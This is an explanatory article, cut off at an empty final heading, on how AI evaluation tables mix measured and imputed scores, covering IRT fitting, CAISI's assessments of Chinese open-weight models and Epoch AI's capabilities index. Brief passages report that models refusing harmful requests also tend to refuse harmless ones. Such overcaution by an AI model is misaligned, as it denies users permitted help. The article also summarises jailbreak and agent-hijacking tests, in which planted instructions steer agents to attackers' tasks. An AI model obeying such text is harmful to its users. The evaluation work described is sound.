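# Combining measured and imputed results in AI safety evaluations

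## What it means to mix measured and imputed scores

Companies, governments and research groups run AI models on standard tests, called benchmarks, to measure what the models can do and how safely they behave. They usually publish the results as a score table, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Readers use these tables to rank models and follow progress, and developers use them to help decide what to release.

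Few tables of evaluation results are complete, because some tests cost too much to run on every model, some runs fail, and developers choose which results to publish. Compilers therefore combine several kinds of scores. A measured score comes from the compilers' own run of the whole test. A developer-reported score comes from the company that made the model. An imputed score is the compilers' estimate, based on other results, for a test that nobody ran in full or published. The remaining cells stay blank. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) published a mixed table for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, with one estimated score and one empty cell among the measured scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting missing results, assembled a much larger table of 84 models by 133 tests, using figures from developers and independent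 testers.

A small invented table is enough to show the difficulty:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 (measured) | 70 (developer-reported) | 30 (measured) |
| Model B | 82 (measured) | 72 (measured) | blank |

Model B looks slightly better, but the 70 and the 72 may come from different procedures, and somebody has to decide how to handle the empty cell.

### How one score comes about

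A score depends on several choices the tester makes, so two testers who differ on any one of them can get different scores for the same model on the same test.

Evaluators first have to decide which version of the model to run, how long it may reason, how much randomness to allow in its answers, and whose computers to run it on. Even the choice of computers can affect the score. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmark results, describes testing several open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, through different hosting companies. Each model took the same test, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, and on one host a model performed identically at all three of its reasoning levels because the setting never reached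 it. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model, the agency's staff used their own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to rule out errors in the set-up.

Tests with the same name can contain different sets of problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that test whether models can fix real faults in published software. OpenAI ran only 477 of them on its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble, according to Epoch AI, while CAISI uses a version with 489. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score about 67% if the tester counted the other 23 as failures.

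Scores also depend on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and token budget that testers use to put a model through a test. (Tokens are fragments of text, and the budget limits how many the model may read and write.) Epoch AI found that four popular code libraries used four different prompts even for plain multiple-choice questions. The prompt mattered little in Epoch AI's own trial, where changing it and the randomness setting moved one model's score between 74% and 80%, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions. The harness matters far more on agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold (the part of the harness that operates the agent) changed GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, treats the combination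 of model and scaffold as the test-taker on agentic tests, which means that one model run with two scaffolds needs two rows.

Next, a judge decides whether each response is a success or a failure. For multiple choice, the judge can be a few lines of code that look for the letter of the chosen answer. For programming tasks, it can be a set of automatic checks. Safety tests often need more interpretation. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety tests with the judges that the tests' makers prescribed. These judges included simple text matching, trained classifiers and general language models.

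Finally, a scoring rule turns the verdicts into one number. It determines whether a half-finished task earns partial credit, whether the score comes from one attempt or an average of many, and how a failed connection counts. In its comparison of hosts, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. For its public results page, it almost always clears such errors before reporting a score.

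Few readers look into any of this. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, criticizes people for comparing headline numbers produced under fundamentally different conditions. How much this matters depends on the test. When Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs, most agreed closely. That is good evidence about a short multiple-choice test but weak evidence about agentic tests, where the harness has much more influence. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, scores can move by 1 to 3 points between runs with identical prompts, and by more than 5 between harnesses. Model B's two-point lead on Test 2, a measured 72 against a developer's 70, could easily come from either kind of variation.

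### Three rules for a blank

Compilers commonly do one of three things with an empty cell: average the scores that exist, count the blank as zero, or estimate it. Model A has all three scores, so its mean is 60 in every case. Model B's is not so steady:

| Rule for Model B's blank | A's mean | B's mean | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average what exists | 60 | 77 | B, by 17 points |
| Count it as zero | 60 | 51.3 | A, by 8.7 points |
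| Estimate it, here as 32 | 60 | 62 | B, by 2 points |

Nothing about either model changes from one line to the next.

Averaging only the scores that exist favours any model that skipped a hard test, though it looks neutral. Leaving out B's third score gives the same result as filling it with B's own average, 77, which is an implausible guess given that A scored 30 on Test 3. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), a paper on picking small sets of test questions, explicitly fills some of its gaps this way, with the model's observed mean. The Institute of the Estonian Language averages only the available scores in *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, its leaderboard of six Estonian-language tests that cover alignment and safety as well as knowledge. It warns users not to read empty cells as zeros and publishes the number of tests behind each average so that users can filter out partial records, which is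 worth doing because of this bias.

Counting a blank as zero makes sense when a missing result is itself a failure, as when an agent crashes halfway through a job. It also removes any reward for skipping hard tests. But if the tester never ran the test, the zero is a made-up result and usually a worse guess than the average.

The 32 is A's score of 30 plus two points, because B beat A by two points on both tests they share. This is by far the most plausible of the three entries, but the ranking now depends on it. B leads only if its true score on Test 3 is above 26. An error of 9 points in the estimate would shift B's mean by 3, which is more than its lead. Without any assumption about the missing score, B's mean could be anywhere from 51.3 to 84.7.

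Compilers can also avoid the choice by discarding data. If they drop Test 3, A averages 75 and B 77, but the comparison loses the only test on which A scored poorly. They can instead drop the models with incomplete results. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for 181 of the 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, after finding no link between the gaps and the models' size, date or overall performance. The check was necessary because results are often missing for a reason, such as an expected bad score.

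### A model that predicts every cell

The estimate of 32 used two models and some subtraction. Evaluators with larger tables use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. CAISI uses the simplest version, the one-parameter logistic or Rasch model. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

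P = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, the model succeeds half the time. A model with θ = 2 has a 73% chance of success on a task with δ = 1 and a 27% chance on one with δ = 3. In practice, the evaluator starts with the successes and failures and uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

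CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 400 points would lift a model from a 50% chance (odds of 1) to 91% (odds of 10), or from 1% to about 9% on a much harder task. In May 2026 CAISI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance. Only the gaps between ratings have meaning, because the zero point is a convention. As Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* notes, a rating of 1600 does not mean twice the strength of 800.

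Evaluators can use this scale to compare models that never took the same test. Under the formula, a model's odds of success on a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, δ, and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), which is the same for every task. To place a model on the scale, evaluators therefore need to know how hard its tasks were, which they can estimate from other models' results.

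Suppose Model C takes two tests, each made up of equally hard questions, and scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second. The second test is then one unit of δ harder. Model D takes only the first test and scores 73%, while Model E takes only the second and scores 50%. Both come out one unit above C, and so equal to each other, although their raw scores are 23 points apart and they have no test in common. This comparison is possible because C took both tests. Without C, or some longer chain of shared tests, the data could not distinguish an able model on a hard test from a weak model on an easy one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* presents this kind of comparison as a main benefit of its index, which uses a related formula.

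The same calculation also predicts the missing scores. If D and E are equally able, D should score 50% on the second test and E should score 73% on the first. Once the evaluator has estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty, the formula predicts a score for every model on every task, whether or not anyone ran the test. A ranking based on these estimates therefore implies predicted scores for all the missing results, even if the published table shows none of them.

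The logistic formula also works on Models A and B if each test stands in for a single task. B's odds are 1.14 times A's on Test 1 and 1.10 times A's on Test 2. Multiplying A's odds on Test 3 by 1.12 gives B a score of 32.4, almost exactly what the subtraction gave. The two methods would diverge near the ends of the scale, where adding two points to a score of 99 gives an impossible 101, while the logistic formula stays below 100.

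All this depends on the formula describing the models reasonably well. It assumes that a single ability underlies performance on every task, so a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in programming violates that assumption. It also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption of equal sharpness on their eight safety tests and rejected it on all eight. They added a second parameter for each question to allow for the differences.

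### Scores that point in different directions

In AI safety, unlike in the examples so far, a higher score is better in only some of the columns. A capability score, for mathematics or science, rises as the model gets more useful. A dangerous-capability score measures abilities such as building working attacks on software, so a higher score is more worrying. A safeguard score shows how well a model and its surrounding filters withstand misuse. One common form is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge marks as successful, where lower is better. An alignment score measures how the model tends to behave, for instance whether it answers truthfully, and whether higher is better depends on what the test's makers chose to count.

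The same test can produce both capability and safeguard scores. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of exercises in attacking a web browser's code engine, to measure how far models could get. It then used ten of the same tasks to count how many messages a model would complete before it refused or a filter blocked it. A high capability score indicates skill, while a high message count indicates weak safeguards. CAISI also ran the leading American models with their system-level safeguards off for the capability tests and on for the safeguard tests, so the same model name refers to a different system in each set of results.

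The effect of a rule for filling in missing scores depends on whether higher or lower scores are better. Zero is the worst possible score in a mathematics column but the best possible one in an attack-success column, so a compiler who enters zeros for missing attack results gives a perfect score to every model that nobody attacked. The cautious entry for a missing attack result would be 100.

Safety scores can correlate negatively even after some are reversed so that higher is always better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored all eight of their safety tests this way, counting whatever response each test rewards as a success. Abilities on two tests of refusing harmful requests still correlated at about −0.7 with ability on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. A single overall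 safety ability fitted the data poorly and accounted for only 47% of the variation between models, while three separate abilities accounted for 77%. If an evaluator assumed a single ability and a model was good at refusing harmful requests, they would impute a high score for answering harmless ones, although the data suggest a low score.

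## US and UK government reports that fill gaps with estimates

CAISI fits its ability scale only to capability tests. Assuming that a single ability underlies the results is safer for these tests than it proved to be for safety tests. Between May and July 2026, CAISI published assessments of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. It produced the Kimi K3 assessment with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In each assessment, at least one model lacked results that the others had.

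### DeepSeek V4 Pro

For the first assessment, CAISI compared four models on nine tests from five domains. It gives each domain equal weight in its overall ratings and splits that weight equally among the domain's tests. The "weight" column below shows each test's share of the overall rating if these nine were the only tests.

| Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
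|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 (imputed) | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 | blank |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
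| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Overall rating | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hard "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve hidden text. According to a footnote, CAISI ran only some of them on DeepSeek V4 and used IRT to estimate the 32% score for the whole set. CAISI does not say how many exercises it ran, how it chose them or why it did not run them all.

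CAISI probably estimated DeepSeek V4's ability from the cyber exercises the model attempted, and perhaps from other tests too, then used the Rasch formula to predict its results on the remaining exercises and averaged the real and predicted results. If CAISI based these predictions on the model's overall rating, near-perfect mathematics results would have raised its cyber score. Predictions based only on the cyber exercises would avoid this effect but be noisier.

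GPT-5.4 mini's run on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, had technical problems. CAISI left that cell empty, although it could have used the same formula to fill it. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek V4 had some usable results on its unfinished test and GPT-5.4 mini had none, but CAISI gives no rule for when it fills a gap.

The ratings in the bottom row are based on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, more than the table shows. CAISI does not list the other seven benchmarks or say which models were tested on them. In a Rasch fit, tasks that a model never attempted do not count toward that model's estimate. GPT-5.4 mini's rating of 749 therefore does not include ARC-AGI-2, which makes up a fifth of the weight for the other three models. This may be why its interval is the widest of the four.

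The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true value. CAISI's description doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek V4's interval allows for the imputation. If CAISI entered only the exercises it ran into the fit, the interval already reflects the missing ones, because fewer results make a wider interval. If it entered the completed 32% as though DeepSeek V4 had attempted all 285 exercises, the interval is too narrow. DeepSeek V4's margin of 28 points is the same as that of GPT-5.5, which has a measured score in every row, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek V4's interval is too narrow. GPT-5.5 solves nearly everything on several tests, and near-perfect scores also widen an interval because they give little information about how far a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of the tasks.

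### The dispute over the eight-month gap

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 trailed the US frontier by about eight months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, the gap looked more like two months.

Brand and Lambert (2026) disputed the finding two weeks later in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the passage, argued that three tests explain the large difference in ratings and that each has a problem. CAISI extrapolated its CTF-Archive-Diamond result from a subset of the test, keeps PortBench private, and scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboards.

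The table supports Brand on the arithmetic. DeepSeek V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests and trails it by one point on a fifth test, yet its rating is 199 points lower. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 4.4 to 5.2 times DeepSeek V4's on the three tests Brand names, but only 1.5 times on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience. CAISI's weighting adds to the effect. If only the nine tests counted, the three Brand names would carry half the weight, and ARC-AGI-2 alone would count as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

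The gap is not necessarily an artefact. All four models score between 87% and 100% on the mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, so those tests can do little to separate a strong model from a very strong one. Any fair method would give more weight to the harder tests.

An error in the imputed score would also probably have little effect on the estimated lag. If the 32% is wrong by 10 points, DeepSeek V4's weighted average changes by 2 points, because the score has a fifth of the weight. At DeepSeek V4's level, that is worth very roughly 20 to 35 rating points. If GPT-5 stood at about 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the US frontier gained about 55 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the error would move the lag by less than a month. This rough calculation ignores the seven benchmarks outside the table, but the imputed score would have to be wildly wrong to reduce the lag from eight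 months to four.

Brand's other two complaints are weaker as they stand. CAISI averages ARC-AGI-2 scores across tasks for every model, so its figures can be compared with each other even if they don't match the public leaderboard. Keeping a test like PortBench private has a real drawback, because outsiders cannot check it, but it also prevents developers from training on it.

CAISI gave three reasons to trust its comparison. It committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick them for their results. It controlled the agent software and the token budgets, allowing a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Each token the model writes counts as one weighted token, and each token it reads counts as a fraction of one. CAISI also reproduced the GPQA-Diamond score DeepSeek had reported, to rule out a faulty installation.

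Committing in advance protects against cherry-picking, but it doesn't justify giving one puzzle test a fifth of the weight. The GPQA check covers only short questions, but two of the three tests that Brand lists are long tasks with tools.

Brand disagrees most with the controlled budgets. He and Nathan Lambert, the newsletter's other writer, would rather test each model with the agent software it works best in, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, than with a simple loop and a fixed allowance of tokens. Budgets can matter on cyber tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the longest tasks a model can handle, in human working time. The figure for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. A common budget is a fair way to compare models given equal resources, but it may underrate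 a model that needs more tokens to reach the same result. It is unclear whether this would favour DeepSeek. Lambert also finds the benchmarks imperfect, but he thinks closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI used the 32 again in July, when it compared GLM-5.2 with four other models, including DeepSeek V4. In the new table, measured scores have a decimal place and a margin, such as 39.3 ± 2.9 for GLM-5.2 on the same exercises. DeepSeek V4's score is given as 32, with a footnote but no decimal place or margin.

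The missing margin can be roughly estimated. The printed margins are standard errors, which measure how far a score would typically stray if the testers drew a fresh set of similar questions. For a score of 32% on all 285 exercises, the standard error would be about 2.8 points. If CAISI had run a random 100 of them, it would be about 4.7 points, before any reduction from using the IRT model. The least certain score in the row is therefore the only one printed without a margin, and readers could easily overestimate the certainty of GLM-5.2's seven-point lead. Even if both models had been run on every exercise, that lead would be less than two standard errors of the difference between their scores.

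DeepSeek V4 has a second gap in this table, on ExploitBench, which CAISI marked "N/A". As in May, CAISI estimated a score only where it had results from part of a run, and otherwise gave none. This is a sensible rule because partial results tie the estimate to the test itself, whereas a score predicted entirely from other tests would only repeat what those tests had already shown.

The overall fit again used 35 models, now with 15 benchmarks. This time CAISI named the older benchmarks that do not appear in the table: Cybench, CVE-Bench, Breakpoint, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU Pro and MMMLU. It also fitted a separate scale for cyber tests. But it dropped ARC-AGI-2 from the suite and no longer explains in its appendix how it weighted the tests.

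The two reports are difficult to compare because CAISI changed its test suite between them. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it six months behind. In the spring, DeepSeek V4 had been eight months behind. The gap may have narrowed partly because GLM-5.2 is a better model and partly because CAISI dropped a puzzle test on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly. Separating these effects requires ratings of both models on the same set of tests, which CAISI published only as a chart.

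Measured scores are also uncertain in ways that the printed margins do not cover. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The standard errors on GLM-5.2's three mathematics scores are between 0.8 and 1.4 points, so the choice of prompt was a bigger source of uncertainty than the number of questions.

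CAISI reported GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and agent hijacking test by test, not on a common scale. (An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in an email or document make it carry out an attacker's task.) A single score would have been misleading because the results varied across tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved the same kind of attack without the malicious framing. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

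The design of these tests also makes them hard to use with IRT. For the malicious requests, CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and reported the one that worked best against each model. It did the same for hijacking with 31 attacks. This is a reasonable way to imitate a determined attacker, but the results for two models in the same chart may come from different attacks, and a Rasch fit requires each item to have the same difficulty for every model. The charts also use different units. Some show the share of requests a model fully complied with, others show the amount of relevant detail in its answers, and the ExploitBench chart shows the number of messages before a refusal.

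### Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had the least data of the three reports. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the two institutes published a week later. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the company hosted the model. They placed Kimi K3 on the overall cyber scale using one benchmark, ExploitBench, while every other model's position came from more tasks across more kinds of cyber work.

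They stated that Kimi K3's confidence interval is wider than the others' and explained why. The interval should therefore account for the uncertainty from having few tasks, whereas it is unclear whether DeepSeek V4's interval accounts for the uncertainty in its imputed score. Kimi K3's interval does not account for the narrowness of the test. ExploitBench's 41 tasks each start from a real flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a Rasch fit treats skill at exploiting such flaws as the same skill as breaking ciphers or attacking websites. If Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at browser attacks, its rating is off by an amount that no interval from this fit would show.

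ExploitBench's partial credit is a further complication, because the Rasch model in CAISI's appendix takes only successes and failures. Each flaw has 16 "flags", running from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program, and the score is the percentage of all flags captured. The testers could count each flaw as one task, with some threshold for success, or treat the 656 flags as separate items. The second approach would make the interval look much narrower than it should be, because flags for the same flaw are not independent. A model that takes full control has usually passed the earlier stages. The institutes refer to 41 tasks but do not explain how they convert flags into successes and failures. PortBench raises the same question, since CAISI scores the share of hidden checks that a model's code passes.

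The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The results were not used in the rating, so they provide one independent check on it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading US models step 28.5. The models rank in the same order on ExploitBench, so the ranking seems sound even if the gaps between them are uncertain.

The reports give different values for one measured score. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24% in the joint assessment published six days later. Chance could explain the difference, but would rarely do so if the second score had a similar margin of error. CAISI obtained the first score using its own re-implementation of the benchmark, with a setting called AutoNudge switched on and a limit of 300 messages per task. The joint assessment doesn't give these details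 or explain the change, so the institutes may have altered the set-up or added more runs.

The difference is small, but it affects comparisons. In the joint report, Kimi K3 scored 32%, 8 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Someone who took each model's score from its own report would get a lead of 10.6 points, a third larger, even though both scores come from the same agency under the same benchmark name.

UK AISI and CAISI refer readers to earlier reports for the details of their method, but those reports contain only about a page on it. In May CAISI promised a more thorough account "in the near future", but as of December 2026 the list of CAISI publications kept by NIST, its parent agency, has no recognisable entry for one. The list does include NIST AI 800-3, which argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing their results. CAISI has adopted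 such a model and given its formula, but outsiders still need the task-level results, the weights and the treatment of partial runs to repeat the calculation.

### Other estimates of the lag

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, some without estimating any missing scores. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compared models directly. AISI has 96 short cyber tasks but used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old ones on an equal basis, in effect dropping tasks to avoid missing scores. Each model had five attempts at each task. When DeepSeek V4 refused a task, the testers asked again, which kept refusals from being counted as lack of skill.

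GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, including Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The lags were longer on simulated network attacks. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4 fell short of a model seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and says its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

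Comparing the two institutes' results is a useful test of CAISI's method because they used different tasks and analyses. One applied IRT to an incomplete table, and the other directly compared results on shared tasks. Both found GLM-5.2 similar to the US model Opus 4.6, with CAISI using its separate cyber scale.

Other cyber estimates fall in the same range. Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic,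 a competitor of Z.ai, and were concerned with GLM-5.3's safeguards, which simple techniques got past between 64% and 100% of the time in their simulated tests.

The wider disagreement between Epoch AI and CAISI is about the time lag in overall capability. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, half of CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4. But the two organisations found similar capability gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI likewise put DeepSeek V4 level with GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in its table.

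Much of the difference comes from how CAISI and Epoch AI convert that distance into months. CAISI counts back to the release of the US model that DeepSeek V4 resembles. Epoch AI counts back to the last day on which the best available model was not significantly better than the open one. If an open model exactly matches GPT-5, CAISI counts from GPT-5's release, while Epoch AI counts from the release of a clearly better model, which may be months later.

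Epoch AI's definition of "clearly better" also favors open-weight models. It refits its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of those trials. When it instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That is a bigger change than the 10-point error in DeepSeek V4's imputed score would cause.

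The choice of tests may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI cautions that its figure could understate the true lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. Two of the three tests that Brand objected to, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, are not public.

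## Leaderboards and indices built from incomplete score tables

CAISI's published tables have only a gap or two each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from which Epoch AI estimated the lag of open-weight models, is based on a mostly empty table. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about 19% of it was filled, with roughly seven results per model. From these scores they estimated one number for each model and two for each benchmark, 255 in all, so they had about five scores for each number they estimated.

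The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores it has, without filling the empty cells first, and publishes a rating for each model.

### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, including GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards and for the last 14 from developers' own reports. Its own runs use a consistent set-up, but Ho and colleagues noted that different models on the outside leaderboards have usually been tested with different scaffolds.

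Most of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks are old question-answering tests such as MMLU, which Epoch AI added to widen the range of difficulty. Cybench, however, measures a dangerous capability, using 40 capture-the-flag exercises. A developer's Cybench score can be hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a 100% success rate in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report published alongside the model), but it had run only 35 of the 40 exercises because of infrastructure constraints. If the model had failed the other five, its score would have been 87.5%. Anthropic also warned that its older Cybench figures might not match the new ones, because it had found correct solutions that its grader had marked as wrong.

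Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick results that make their models look good. As a safeguard, it relies on the other 45 benchmarks, where it or an independent group reports the results whatever the outcome. The statistical model also offers some protection. If every developer exaggerated its MMLU score by three points, the effect would mostly be to make the estimated difficulty of MMLU slightly too low, and the ranking would barely change. The ranking is distorted when some developers exaggerate more than others, or publish only their good results.

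Honest differences in set-up can have the same effect as exaggeration. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't identify which ones. This gap doesn't affect the index, which uses Epoch AI's own GPQA figures, but a similar gap on one of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks would.

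### From raw scores to a rating

Epoch AI first puts the scores on a common range from 0 to 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses blindly gets about 25%, so Epoch AI rescales the results so that 25% becomes 0 and a raw 70% becomes 60%. It also adjusts for faulty questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems, which leaves 57% as the highest score a model could properly earn, so a raw 30% becomes about 53%. This assumes that models earn nothing on faulty questions. If a model did earn points on them, its adjusted score is too high. When a model has results on both the original and the corrected version, Epoch AI uses only the corrected one.

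The rescaling can also make a formatting problem look like a lack of ability. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA-Diamond, below the guessing rate, because it often failed to write its answer in the required format. Rescaling would make a score of 15% negative, and the method's next step would raise it only to 0.1%.

Epoch AI then takes each model's best score on each benchmark across the available settings, such as the amount of reasoning or the hosting company. This is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do, but the highest of several noisy results is usually too high. Suppose four settings are equally good and each result varies by about 3 points from run to run. The best of the four will, on average, be about 3 points above the true level, while a single result has no such upward bias. This favors models that testers run in many configurations, often the well-known ones.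 The best setting can also differ between benchmarks, so the rating may describe a combination of settings that nobody can use at the same time.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab avoided this in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild of the index that gives every reasoning setting its own row. This makes the table even sparser, with only 6% of the cells filled.

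Models with too few results don't get a rating. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks sets the minimum at four scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is stricter and requires at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling, though a model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones. The stricter rule makes sense because a score of 99% shows only that the test was too easy. However, a very strong model could have ten results and still go unrated if seven of them were above 0.9.

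The formula for the fit is

predicted score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones), and σ is the same function as in the Rasch model. Unlike CAISI, Epoch AI applies its formula to whole benchmarks and lets the slope vary. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, show how much this matters:

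| Model's rating | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more rating points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. The same measurement error therefore changes the implied rating more on WeirdML. Near the middle of the curve, a score that is 5 percentage points too high implies a rating 2.5 points too high on WeirdML and about 1 point too high on ARC-AGI.

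The original paper used least squares, choosing the values that made the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The fit assumes that actual scores scatter around the predicted score μ with a standard deviation of 2s√(μ(1 − μ)), where s is the benchmark's own noise level. If s is 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the predicted score is 50%, and 6 points when it is 90%. The fit estimates s from the data, so a benchmark whose results often disagree with the others has less influence. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's plausible capability values and an interval that covers the middle 90% of them. The fit uses no information about release dates, companies or computing power.

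The fit assigns one noise level to each benchmark, so it treats every score on that benchmark as equally reliable. It doesn't distinguish an average over 16 runs from a single run, or a careful outside test from a hasty one.

In the last step, Epoch AI stretches and shifts each set of plausible values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two models have no error margin because their scores are fixed, though their abilities are still uncertain. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. New results for either anchor can therefore move the whole list, and Epoch AI warns that ratings may shift slightly even for models whose own data haven't changed. Whether a point means the same at 110 as at 150 depends on whether the logistic formula is right.

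### When the data run out

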